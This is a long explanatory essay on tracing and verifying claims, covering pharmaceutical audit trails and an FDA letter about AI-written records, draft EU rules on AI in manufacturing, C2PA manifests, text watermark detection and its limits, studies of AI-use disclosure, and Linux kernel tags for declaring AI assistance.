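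Even if lawyers cited fewer invented cases, they could still misdescribe real ones. Hicks describes AI mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. Even for Mata, Charlotin's entry lists misrepresented decisions as well as invented ones. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that requires verification that the authorities cited in filings "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could read "accurately cited" as requiring only correct names and page numbers, or as requiring a faithful description of the ruling. Only the stricter reading would require checking that the ruling supports the claim it is cited for.

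### Custody for a sentence

An organisation can apply many of the evidence log's practices to its written claims. It can number each claim, as the detective numbered the laptop, and have people sign when they pass it on or change it. It can save an untouched copy of each source, along with its hash, and have everyone work from duplicates.

Comparing hashes stops working as soon as somebody rewrites the sentence. The library's annual report gave 41,200 visits. One newspaper might round this to "about 41,000 visits", which is harmless. Another might write that 41,200 people visited the library, which is wrong because many of them came more than once. Each version has a new hash, and the hashes don't show which one changed the meaning. A person or a program has to compare the new sentence with the old one and record the result. Evidence rooms don't need this step, because a good copy of evidence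 is identical to the original.

Custody is harder to track for a published sentence than for a laptop. The laptop is in one place at a time, and the evidence clerk can refuse to release it without a signature, whereas the sentence can be copied into twenty reports within hours by people who don't have to tell anyone. An organisation can log the copies in its own systems, but to track the others it can only attach the claim's number and source and hope that people keep them.

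Courts also benefit from having an opposing side that wants to find mistakes. The airline's lawyers questioned the cases in Mata, defence lawyers wrote to Neals about his opinion, and the Mississippi attorney general's office asked Wingate to correct his order. Few company reports have such a reader, so the company would have to assign someone to look for mistakes before publication.

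## Laboratory records and audit trails in regulated science

US regulations require every company that makes medicines to have a quality unit, whose staff must review the records of each batch before the company releases it. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later check whether they did. Usually neither the quality unit nor the inspectors watched the laboratory test the batch, so both depend on records that trace a result back to when somebody observed it.

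### The ALCOA principles

The agency's guidance on such records is FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), where CGMP stands for current good manufacturing practice. FDAnews' *FDA Releases Data Integrity Guidance in Q&A Format* quotes the five requirements, whose initials spell ALCOA. Suppose a laboratory measures the water in a powdered ingredient, which must not exceed 5.0%:

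| Principle | What it means for the water reading |
|---|---|
| Attributable | The record names the analyst who ran the test |
| Legible | Somebody else can read it years later |
| Contemporaneous | The analyst wrote it down at the time, not from memory at the end of the shift |
| Original | The laboratory keeps the instrument's printout or a true copy |
| Accurate | The number in the record is the number the instrument gave |

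A reader can see from the record alone whether it has a name, a time and a printout. To judge accuracy, the reader has to compare the entry with the printout, and a badly calibrated instrument could make both wrong.

Regulators have since extended the list to ALCOA+, which adds that data should be complete, consistent, enduring and available, although the inspectors' organisation PIC/S describes these as implicit in the original five. Completeness matters because an accurate record can still mislead, as when a laboratory tests a powder three times and keeps only the passing result. ALCOA++, a term from the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023), adds traceability, which GMP Publishing explains as documenting every change in the data that accompany a record.

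### Correcting a number

The instrument prints 3.5%, but the analyst types 5.3%, which is over the limit. In a paper notebook she would strike out the wrong number with a single line, so that it stayed readable, and add her initials and the date. A computer system does the same job with an audit trail, a time-stamped log of each entry and change that keeps the earlier version:

| When | Who | What the system recorded |
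|---|---|---|
| 9 June, 10:02 | Analyst | Entered water content: 5.3% |
| 9 June, 10:41 | Analyst | Changed 5.3% to 3.5%. Reason: digits swapped, printout 118 reads 3.5% |
| 9 June, 15:20 | Second analyst | Signed. Meaning: review |
| 10 June, 09:15 | Quality unit | Signed. Meaning: approval |

The correction turns a failing result into a passing one, so the second analyst ought to be suspicious. If the system had replaced the old number, she would have seen only 3.5% and had no reason to look further. The reason recorded for the change matters as much as the old value. "Typing error" would fit a fraudulent correction as well as an honest one, but with "printout 118" she can check the printout and settle the question in a minute.

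The US rule on electronic records is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 21 CFR Part 11. The US Government Publishing Office's edition, GPO (2014), contains its provisions on access and audit trails. Drug makers in the European Union follow European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), and the Commission and PIC/S published a much stricter draft revision in July 2025. The three texts would treat the analyst's correction differently:

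| | 21 CFR Part 11 | Annex 11 (2011) | Annex 11 (2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | Required | Company decides after assessing the risk | Required wherever users can create, change or delete data |
| Old value | A change must not obscure it | Log of changes, without further detail | Stored with the new value |
| Reason for the change | Not mentioned | Company must document it | System asks for it and stores it |

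Part 11 is still in force. However, according to *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a guide by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, FDA uses discretion in enforcing some of the rule's audit-trail provisions.

An audit trail is reliable only if access to the system is controlled. If three analysts share a password, the log can't show which of them changed a number, so Part 11 limits each system to authorised people. The draft Annex 11 also denies administrator rights to anyone who works in production or testing. No user may edit the log. Only an administrator who isn't involved in the work may switch it off or change the system clock, and both actions must be logged. Someone who could set the clock back could pass off Tuesday's result as Monday's.

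PIC/S acknowledges in the draft that reading every entry in an audit trail "may not be effective". It wants colleagues who did not do the work to look for risky changes, normally before the company releases the batch, and to verify the reasons given for those changes.

### What a signature means

An electronic signature under Part 11 must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature. eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations* lists review, approval, responsibility and authorship as example meanings. In the library, the clerk could have signed the visits figure for "review" and the director could have signed both figures for "responsibility".

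The word "review" is still as vague as "support checked" is for a citation, since the second analyst could have checked the printout or only glanced at the screen. Under the draft Annex 11, if somebody changes a record after another person has signed it, the system must either block the change or show the record as unsigned, so that an old approval can't cover new content.

### A warning letter about AI-written records

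The FDA wrote its 2018 guidance after a rise in data-integrity violations. The law firm Duane Morris reports that the violations had led to warning letters, import alerts and consent decrees (court-enforced settlements).

FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a letter dated 2 April 2026, involves records that an AI system wrote. According to the letter, the company made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including products for shingles and genital herpes. Inspectors who visited in October 2025 found insects and leaves in the building. Purolea was selling its drugs without testing the batches for microbes. It also relied on suppliers' certificates for its ingredients without having established that the suppliers' tests were reliable.

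Purolea's owner told FDA inspectors that she had used AI agents to write the company's product specifications, procedures and master production records to comply with FDA's rules. Nobody had adequately reviewed these documents, and FDA treated that as a violation in itself. The inspectors also pointed out that Purolea had never validated its manufacturing process, meaning it had not shown that the process reliably gives a good product. The owner replied that she hadn't known about this requirement because the AI agent had never told her.

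FDA concluded that the drugs were "adulterated", a legal term that covers products made in dirty conditions or without proper controls. It objected that Purolea had not tested each batch and so had no scientific evidence that all of them were free of harmful microbes. It did not report finding a contaminated bottle. Purolea stopped production, and FDA asked how the company would verify the products still on sale. An audit trail would not have helped verify them, because nobody had made the observations it would have traced.

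Purolea would probably have received a warning letter without any AI, given the insects and the missing tests. Still, Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) describes a change in FDA's approach, since its earlier letters about AI concerned whether the AI system was a medical device. FDA told Purolea that if it resumed production, an authorised person in its quality unit would have to review and clear anything an AI agent produced. The validation problem shows that this person needs to know the requirements well, because someone who only looks for mistakes in the text may not notice that a whole requirement is missing.

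### When AI extracts a value or drafts an analysis

Suppose the laboratory receives 40 scanned certificates from its suppliers and has a language model copy the water content from each into a database. One certificate gives 8.5%, but the model enters 3.5%.

The company is legally responsible for that number. FDA already regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer, and nothing in the Purolea letter suggests that FDA would let a company blame an AI agent. But the record should also name the model. If the database shows only the employee who ran the program, as though she had typed the number herself, nobody can later find the other 39 values that the same model read. The employee's signature should then mean "review", and only if she has compared the numbers with the certificates.

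The existing rules were not written for programs that write to a database without a person entering the data. Part 11 requires a log of "operator entries and actions", and the draft Annex 11 requires a log of "all manual user interactions". Read literally, the draft's phrase might not cover such a program. A laboratory can close this gap by giving the program its own user account, so that its entries appear under its own name, and by not letting that account sign anything.

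When a model extracts a value from a certificate, the certificate is the original record and the model's output is a copy. Two requirements in the 2011 Annex 11 fit this case, although neither mentions AI. When a company transfers data to another format, it should check that the data have not changed "in value and/or meaning". Critical data entered by hand need a further check by a second person or by validated software.

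A drafted analysis is harder to check because there is no earlier document to compare its wording with. If a model writes that the powder's water content "shows no upward trend", the laboratory needs to keep the measurements given to the model, the prompt, the model's version and settings, and the unedited output. US intelligence analysts already record much of this for their AI tools. Without the unedited output, an inspector reading the final report couldn't tell whether the reviewer corrected the model's reasoning or only its spelling.

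The original output needs to be kept because running the prompt again may give a different answer, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Laboratories have a similar problem, since many tests use up the sample and a repeat measurement rarely gives exactly the same number. They keep the original reading as evidence of what happened and repeat the test to find out whether the result holds up. Getting the same output twice would also be little evidence that the 8.5% certificate was read correctly, because a program that always gives the same output for the same scan would misread it as 3.5% every time.

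### The draft rules on AI in Europe

The draft *Annex 22*, which the European Commission and PIC/S published alongside the revised Annex 11, puts much more emphasis on repeatability. In critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it would allow only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It states that companies should not use language models for such work. In less critical work, a qualified person would have to take responsibility for the language model's output.

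The restriction makes some sense. When a batch turns out to be faulty, an investigator can rerun a fixed model on the same input, get the same decision, and change one detail at a time to find the cause. A saved output from a language model shows what the model wrote but is less useful for finding out why.

Repeatability does not make a model more accurate on new material, though. A company can only estimate how often any model will err on next month's certificates, and with enough test cases it can estimate this for a language model too. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, asked the drafters to state what they expect of such models instead of excluding them. GMP Publishing says this was one of the main themes of the consultation and that many respondents preferred rules based on the risk of each use.

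Much of the draft would also be useful for language models. Before testing a model, a company must set a pass mark at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. It therefore has to find out how often its own staff make mistakes, which many companies may never have measured. The model should mark a case "undecided" when its confidence is very low. The company must consider testing again after any change to the model or the process around it.

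The draft also requires independent test data. The people who build the model should never have seen the data, and the company must record when and how many times it used them. A laboratory that buys access to a commercial language model could meet this requirement with its own unpublished certificates, but it would struggle to do so with public documents, which may have been in the model's training text.

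Annex 22 is not yet in force. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. According to EMA (2026) notes of a February meeting, there were about 1,300 comments, and the final text was expected by the end of the year. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described it as a draft on 4 November 2026. The revised Annex 11 went through the same consultation and also seems to still be a draft.

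The ban on language models may not last. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) announced a workshop for 30 June and 1 July, where the agency planned to ask experts how far safeguards can prevent or catch fabricated data and whether human oversight is enough to keep results traceable. It also planned to ask whether some critical decisions should remain off limits to the models whatever the safeguards.

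None of the US FDA documents that IFPMA (2026), a trade federation of drug companies, lists is a close equivalent of Annex 22, though they include guidance on using AI to support regulatory decisions. US and EU rules may still end up similar, because FDA and EMA jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development in January 2026, and ISPE reports that two FDA staff sit on the group drafting Annex 22.

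### Complete records of a wrong answer

A laboratory can follow every ALCOA principle and still do poor science. If the analyst takes her sample from the top of a drum, where the powder is driest, the record will show her name, the time, the printout and a correct moisture reading of 3.5%, but the drum as a whole may contain too much water. An auditor who checks the entry against the printout will find nothing wrong, because the mistake was in the choice of sample.

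Sachin Bhandari, a consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a similar failure with AI. A European drug company had built a tool that read reports of deviations from the approved process and proposed how serious each one was. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the company compared several months of results by site, they noticed that one site never had a deviation rated above medium risk. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool gave low or medium ratings to reports that lacked words such as "sterile", including some deviations that should have been rated high.

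The reviewers saw one plausible classification at a time, so more detail in each approval would not have exposed the problem. The company could find it only because it had kept the results and could sort them by site. It now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data were not used to train it.

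## Signed manifests, watermarks and declarations of AI use

An audit trail can show which entries an AI program made, but it stays on the laboratory's system. Someone who receives a report or photograph by email doesn't see it, so a record of AI use has to travel with the content to reach them. A program can attach a signed record to a file, a language model can leave a statistical pattern in its choice of words, or an author can add a sentence saying she used AI. Since August 2026, EU law has required AI companies to mark what their systems produce.

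### Inside a signed manifest

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard for manifests. A manifest is a signed record that is attached to a file and states how people and programs made and edited it. The coalition had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*.

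Suppose a library's photographer takes a picture of a flooded reading room with a camera that supports the standard. A colleague then uses an AI tool to remove a bucket from the picture. The camera and the editing program each add a manifest:

| Part of the manifest | Camera | Editing program |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about the file | Created with this model of camera | Opened, then edited with an AI tool |
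| Hash | Of the original picture | Of the edited picture |
| Signature | Made with the camera's key | Made with the program's key |
| Link to an earlier version | None | The camera's picture and its manifest |

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes how the camera builds its manifest. The camera records statements about the picture, then computes a hash of the picture and stores it as another statement, which ties the manifest to this file. It lists all the statements in a structure called a claim, signs the claim, and embeds the manifest in the image file.

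When the colleague saves her edit, her program makes a new manifest and names the camera's version as the "parent". C2PA (2025) also allows links to components, such as a clip inside a longer video, and to inputs, such as the prompt given to an AI system. The program checks each earlier version as it adds the link, and records the result.

To check a manifest, a reader's software recomputes the hash, tests the signature, and looks for the signer's certificate on a list of trusted issuers. If somebody had darkened the water in the picture with a program that ignores the standard, the hash would no longer match. If another program then signed the darkened picture, the new manifest would be valid, but its history could omit the darkening, and the reader would have to rely on whoever signed last.

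C2PA says its software checks whether a manifest's record is "well-formed and free from tampering", but not whether the record is true. If the photographer had pointed the camera at an AI-made picture of a flood on a screen, the camera would have signed an accurate record of taking a photograph.

Manifests are also easy to lose, because converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove them. The standard's partial remedy is to store a copy of the manifest in a database, which software can search using an invisible watermark in the picture or a fingerprint computed from its content. This works only if somebody stored the copy beforehand.

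According to C2PA, the standard extended manifests to plain text documents only in version 2.3. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes how version 2.4 can embed a manifest in the text itself, as invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. A journalist who pastes the library's whole report would also copy the manifest. If she pastes only two sentences into her article, they will not match a hash of the whole report.

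### How word choice carries a watermark

A text watermark is carried in the choice of words, so nothing has to be attached to the text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could equally well be "overcast" or "grey". A language model normally chooses between them with a random number, but a watermarking model uses a secret key and the preceding few words instead. Readers can't see any difference, but someone with the key can test whether the words in a passage fit the choices the key would have produced.

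Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. In simplified form, the statistical trace comes from choosing between two candidate words at each step, both drawn from the model's usual probabilities. The key and the three preceding words determine an effectively random score between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the model outputs the candidate with the higher score. If both candidates are the same word, the scores have no effect.

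Words in ordinary text have an average score of 0.5. The higher of two random scores averages two thirds. So if the model has a real choice at half of its words, the average for the whole passage rises to about 0.58. The detector only has to compute the average, but it needs enough words to rule out luck:

| Passage | Expected average score | Chance that unmarked text of this length scores as high |
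|---|---|---|
| 20 marked words | 0.58 | About 1 in 10 |
| 200 marked words | 0.58 | Less than 1 in 40,000 |
| 200 marked words after somebody changes a quarter of them | 0.53 | About 1 in 10 |

Editing weakens a watermark disproportionately, because each word's score also depends on the three words before it. If somebody changes one word in four at random, the chance that a word and the three before it all survive is 0.75 to the fourth power, or 32%. Changing a quarter of the words therefore removes about two thirds of the watermark and makes the passage as hard to recognise as an unedited one of 20 words. A full paraphrase removes nearly all of the watermark.

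Factual writing carries a weaker watermark for a different reason. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, after which only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermarking key has no other word to select. The same applies to most computer code. This makes watermarks less useful for tracking claims, since a sentence made of names, dates and figures has little room for one.

In this simplified version, the method doesn't favour any word overall, since it favours "grey" after some phrases and "overcast" after others. Some critics say that it must make the writing worse because it interferes with the choice of words, but Anthropic cites a test in which Google watermarked some of its Gemini chatbot's responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code on marking, says that quality suffers only in very short texts.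 According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the drafters discussed a threshold with the main AI companies and set it at 200 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model handles), or about 150 words.

### Published tests

OpenAI published test results for its text watermark in October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages when OpenAI set it to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17%.

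Suppose a school collects 1,000 short essays, and pupils have used the model to write half of them. If the pupils hand in the model's text unchanged, the detector flags 400 of the 500 AI-written essays and 5 of the other 500. If they change a quarter of the words, it flags only 85 of the AI-written essays and still flags 5 of the others. About 94% of the flagged essays are then AI-written, but so are 415 of the 910 unflagged ones. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that an essay is AI-written only from 50% to 46%.

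False alarms can outnumber correct ones when real cases are rare, as in the search for missile launchers. If only 20 of the 1,000 essays came from the model and the pupils had edited them, the school would get about three correct alarms and ten false ones. The Next Web (2026) criticised Anthropic in August for not publishing false-positive or false-negative rates for Claude.

A watermark detector can correctly identify Claude's words and still mislead people about who wrote the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that human writing may carry the watermark even if Claude only proofread or translated it. A proofread essay contains only a few of Claude's words, and Anthropic says they may be too few to detect. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the watermark is as strong as in text Claude wrote from scratch. If a researcher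 writes up her results in Portuguese and has Claude translate them, the paper she publishes will be fully watermarked.

The watermark doesn't identify a user, an organisation or a conversation. That protects privacy, but it also prevents anyone from using the mark to trace a faulty batch of text to its prompt. Each detector recognises only its own company's key, so someone who wanted to rule out all AI involvement would have to use a detector from every company that watermarks its text, and would still not know whether a model without watermarks had been used.

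Few people can use even one text detector. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* limits its detector to a private preview for some businesses and groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, while anyone can check the manifests on Claude's files. OpenAI is also giving researchers access first. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection early technologies "with significant limitations", but a study for the European Commission (2026) calls the existing techniques promising. The study assesses them partly by how hard a mark is to learn and forge, which matters because a forger could make a genuine statement look machine-made.

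### The EU's duty to mark

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts different duties on companies that provide AI systems and organisations that publish the systems' output. Providers must make sure that users know when they are talking to a chatbot and, under paragraph 2, that output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Paragraph 4 requires publishers to tell people visibly when they use a deepfake or AI-generated text on a matter of public interest.

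The dates have confused many people, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed one of them a week before it was due:

| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus came into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 began to apply, and providers had to mark the output of any system launched from then on |
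| 2 December 2026 | Providers had to mark the output of older systems too |
| 2 February 2027 | Deadline in the code for making different companies' watermark detectors work together |

According to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me?*, the Digital Omnibus on AI extended only one deadline under Article 50, though people have mistaken it for a general delay. Providers got four more months, until 2 December, to mark the output of systems already on the market. The duties on deepfakes, public-interest text and chatbots kept their original date of 2 August. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the same two dates.

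The extension has ended. A provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the code as practical help with these duties. Companies that decline to sign it still have to obey the law. By Anthropic's count, about 190 organisations had signed by mid-August. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region.

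COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that content already in circulation before 2 August can stay unmarked, though the Commission recommends marking it where feasible. But PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* explains that publishers still had to label a public-interest text generated in July if it was published in September.

Two exemptions limit what a reader can infer. Providers do not have to mark the output of tools that only assist with standard editing, but CREATe points out that they still can, so lightly edited human text may carry a watermark. Publishers can leave the visible label off public-interest text if it has had genuine human review or editorial control, as CEPA's *AI's Rubberstamp* reports, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

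The exemption for reviewed text is sensible, because an editor's check is more useful to readers than a warning about origin. But the law doesn't require the publisher to replace the label with a note of what the editor checked. An article without a label might be human work, an AI draft that an editor compared with its sources, or an AI draft that an editor only skimmed. The provider's duty still applies, so the article may contain a watermark that readers have no way to detect.

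Other governments have different rules. California requires large providers to embed marks of origin in images, video and audio but leaves out text. China requires visible labels as well as hidden ones.

### What authors declare

Scientific journals mostly rely on authors to report their use of AI. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks authors to disclose this use when they submit a paper. It asks them to describe help with writing in the acknowledgements and use in data analysis or figures in the methods. Authors may not list a chatbot as a co-author, because it can't be responsible for the work.

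The publisher Elsevier supplies a standard declaration in which authors name the AI tool they used and their reason for using it. They also state that they reviewed and edited the output as needed and take full responsibility. The wording about checking is the same for every paper, so an author could sign it honestly after opening every cited paper or after only correcting punctuation.

Very few authors declare their use of AI. In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (2025), Yongyuan He and Yi Bu examined 5,114 journals and found that 70% had a policy on AI, usually one requiring disclosure. They then searched the full text of 164,000 papers and found disclosures of AI use in only 76 of the roughly 75,000 published since 2023, about one in a thousand. Signs of AI writing had increased at much the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

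Detected use is far more common than declared use. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues measured how much more often words such as "delves" appeared after ChatGPT came out, using more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. They estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of abstracts published in 2024. At that rate, around 10,000 of He and Bu's 75,000 recent papers would have AI-edited abstracts, more than a hundred times the number that declared it.

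That ratio is only a rough guide, because the two teams studied different papers and the figure for 2023 would be lower. Some authors may also have declared their use of AI in a cover letter that readers never see, or used it only to correct their English, which some publishers don't ask them to report. Even so, these explanations would have to account for thousands of papers. Readers can infer almost nothing from the lack of a declaration about whether an author used AI.

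### What a label does to readers

Authors have some reason not to disclose their use of AI, since a label can reduce their credibility. In two experiments published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. Labeling a headline "false" had about three times the effect.

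Labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered belief in true ones as well as false ones. Altay and Gilardi traced this effect to readers' assumption that nobody had supervised the AI system. Readers took a label that gave only a headline's origin as evidence that nobody had checked it.

In an online experiment in China in spring 2024, 433 participants each read eight posts about food and health, four accurate and four false, all written by GPT-4. They rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the ratings of accurate posts by about 0.2 points but raised those of false posts.

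The researchers suggest that participants thought of AI as objective, and so found false but factual-sounding posts more believable. The notice may instead have simply made participants less sure of themselves. The team had chosen accurate posts that people in a pretest found credible and false ones that they did not, so less certainty would have moved both sets of ratings towards the middle of the scale. Either way, the notice made people worse at telling true posts from false ones, even though it was correct on every post that carried it.

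*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read a message about one of four policies, such as whether colleges should pay athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about its author. The messages moved support for the policies by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect, although nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it. Origin may have mattered in the headline experiment but not in this one because readers can judge a policy argument by its reasons, while a bare headline gives them little to judge except its source.

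The timing of disclosure also matters. *Disclosure Dilemma* (Long et al., 2025) compared early disclosure, late disclosure, no mention and a false denial in AI-written health messages. People thought less of a source when they found out afterwards that it had used AI without saying so, but those who knew from the start learned less from the message. An organisation that expects to be found out should therefore disclose early, while one that doesn't expect it has an incentive to say nothing. There were 76 declarations in 75,000 papers, which suggests that many authors either made that calculation or never thought about disclosure.

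### When a mark of origin is worth having

Unlike declarations, automatic marks don't depend on the author. They also require no manual work on each sentence, whereas an intelligence analyst might spend five minutes on each source descriptor. Anthropic says its watermark has a negligible effect on speed and adds nothing to the price. Even a watermark that survives moderate editing only 17% of the time would probably reveal far more AI text than authors now disclose.

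Signed manifests are most useful for official material. Suppose a town council signs all its flood warnings and evacuation maps and tells residents how to check the signatures. A forger can copy the council's logo but not its signature, so residents would have reason to call the council before acting on an unsigned map. The council controls each file from its creation and can publish the signed original for comparison. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) similarly distinguishes controlled settings, where watermarks can help, from the open internet, where people can remove or bypass them.

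Ferrara also warns that once convincing fakes are common, people can dismiss real evidence as fake. A signature also helps to counter this. If a contractor claimed that the library's flood photograph was AI-made, the library could produce the camera's signed manifest, and the contractor would have to explain how a fake came to have it.

These advantages matter less when someone wants to know whether a claim is true. The council's signature would be just as valid on a map that showed the wrong road as closed. An unmarked text could be by a person, by a model without a watermark, or by a model whose watermark somebody has edited out. Neither a signature nor a missing watermark is a check on the content, so treating signed or unmarked material as more reliable would make unchecked claims look verified.

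Another problem, according to The Next Web, is that the watermark catches honest users and misses people who deliberately misuse AI. The researcher who had Claude translate her paper did nothing improper, but her text carries a strong mark. Someone who invents results with Claude can have a second model rewrite them, which will probably remove the mark. If readers then trust marked text less, as they did in the headline experiments, even the researcher's accurate sentences will lose credibility, while the invented results will escape that distrust without anyone having checked them.

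A better label might also mention checks. The paper on the Chinese experiment proposes, but does not test, adding a second notice to unverified posts, saying that nobody has independently verified the information. This would at least separate whether AI was used from whether anyone checked the result, which participants in the headline experiments confused. The translated paper could then carry a mark of AI use beside a note that two reviewers had checked its data.

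### Matching text against logs of output

*Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using 'Fuzzy Provenance' Solutions*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a way to identify AI text without a mark inside it. A reader could highlight a passage and see, within one click, where else the same words appear online. As an optional addition, AI companies would open the logs of their free models to search engines, and a match would appear as, say, a "ChatGPT Record" with the date of the conversation.

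The logs would contain only the model's answers, after software had removed personal details. By the memo's estimate, even 200 million weekly users would produce only billions of conversations a year, which search engines could handle. In the memo's example, a reader searches for the wording of a dubious claim about carrots and cancer. If the only match is a chatbot's log, the reader has good reason to be sceptical.

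Unlike a watermark, a log works equally well on names and figures, and it can identify a single distinctive sentence, which is too short for a watermark's statistical test. It also gives a date. If the log entry is older than every other copy, the sentence may have started with the model. If a web page had the sentence first, the model may have copied it, or a user may have pasted it in and asked for corrections. A log that contains only the model's answers wouldn't show which happened.

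But the search needs an exact match, so changing a word or two can make it fail. The scheme would not cover paid models or models that people run on their own computers. Privacy is a harder problem, because someone might use the answers alone to work out who asked a question. The memo considers letting users choose whether to take part, but concedes that this might make the system much less reliable. Companies may also object that competitors could train their own models on the logs.

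An organisation can avoid most of these difficulties by searching only its own logs. If a firm keeps every output its staff get from AI systems, an editor can search those outputs for any doubtful sentence in a draft. If it also keeps the prompts and attached documents, she can check whether the model took a figure from a spreadsheet or produced it without a source.

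## Linux kernel tags for AI help, review and responsibility

Searching a log can show where a sentence came from, but not who decided to use it or what they checked first. Linux kernel developers record both in a few lines of plain text at the end of each change's explanation. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs most web servers and, in modified form, Android phones. To change it, a developer emails a patch, which lists the lines of code to remove or add and explains why. The maintainer of that part of the kernel accepts or rejects it. Accepted patches pass from maintainer to maintainer until they reach Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say. A program called Git then stores each patch and its explanation permanently as a "commit".

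### Reading the end of a patch

Suppose Ana Ruiz repairs the code for an outdoor thermometer that has been showing −5 degrees as 251. She does this in spring 2026, when contributors still had to declare help from AI. Her patch might end like this, though a real one would include email addresses:

| Line | What it records |
|---|---|
| Fixes: 3f9c2a71b0de ("thermo: support outdoor sensors") | The earlier commit that introduced the mistake |
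| Reported-by: Ben Okafor | Ben found the bug |
| Assisted-by: Inkwell:inkwell-2 sparse | An AI tool called Inkwell helped, and so did sparse, a program that scans code for errors |
| Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz | Ana certifies that she has the right to submit the patch |
| Tested-by: Ben Okafor | The patch worked when Ben tried it |
| Reviewed-by: Mei Tan | Mei examined the patch and found it acceptable |
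| Signed-off-by: Tom Berg | Tom, a maintainer, passed the patch on and certifies that he had the right to |

The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* defines most of these lines, which developers call tags. Signed-off-by is a legal statement, the Developer's Certificate of Origin. Ana certifies that she wrote at least part of the patch and may submit it under an open-source licence, or that she based it on earlier work whose licence allows this. Tom can instead certify that he received the patch from someone else and did not modify it. Nobody may sign anonymously. The sign-offs appear in the order in which people handled the patch, so they also record its chain of custody.

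Ana's sign-off isn't evidence that the thermometer now works. Ben's test is some evidence, but the documentation requires only that a test succeeded "in some environment", so he may have tried just one sensor on one cold morning. Mei's review doesn't give Ana the right to submit code that belongs to her employer. In a laboratory, an electronic signature must include its meaning, such as review or authorship. The kernel's tags also show what each signature means, and each tag has a published definition.

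The code after "Fixes" is the start of the earlier commit's hash. People who maintain older kernel versions can use it to find which ones contain the mistake and need the repair. The US intelligence agencies had no such link in 2004, when they recalled Curveball's reports and could not list the assessments that relied on them.

If Ana later changes the patch substantially, she is supposed to remove the Tested-by and Reviewed-by lines, because Ben and Mei approved an earlier version. She decides whether a change is substantial, but if it is, she also has to ask them to look again.

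### The rule on AI assistants

Sasha Levin, a kernel developer at Nvidia, first tried to use the existing Co-developed-by tag to declare a language model's help. That tag denotes an author, and each co-author must also sign off. According to LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, another developer suggested using a new tag, such as Assisted-by, instead. Levin drafted a rule in December 2025, and the *History log* for the rule's file shows that Torvalds merged it on 10 February 2026. The rule came out with version 7.0 of the kernel.

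Contributors had to name the AI tool and model version, followed by any specialised analysis programs. They didn't have to list ordinary tools such as text editors. Michael Bommarito's April 2026 patch, for example, has one Assisted-by line for Claude Opus 4.6, another for GPT-5.4, and a single sign-off in his name.

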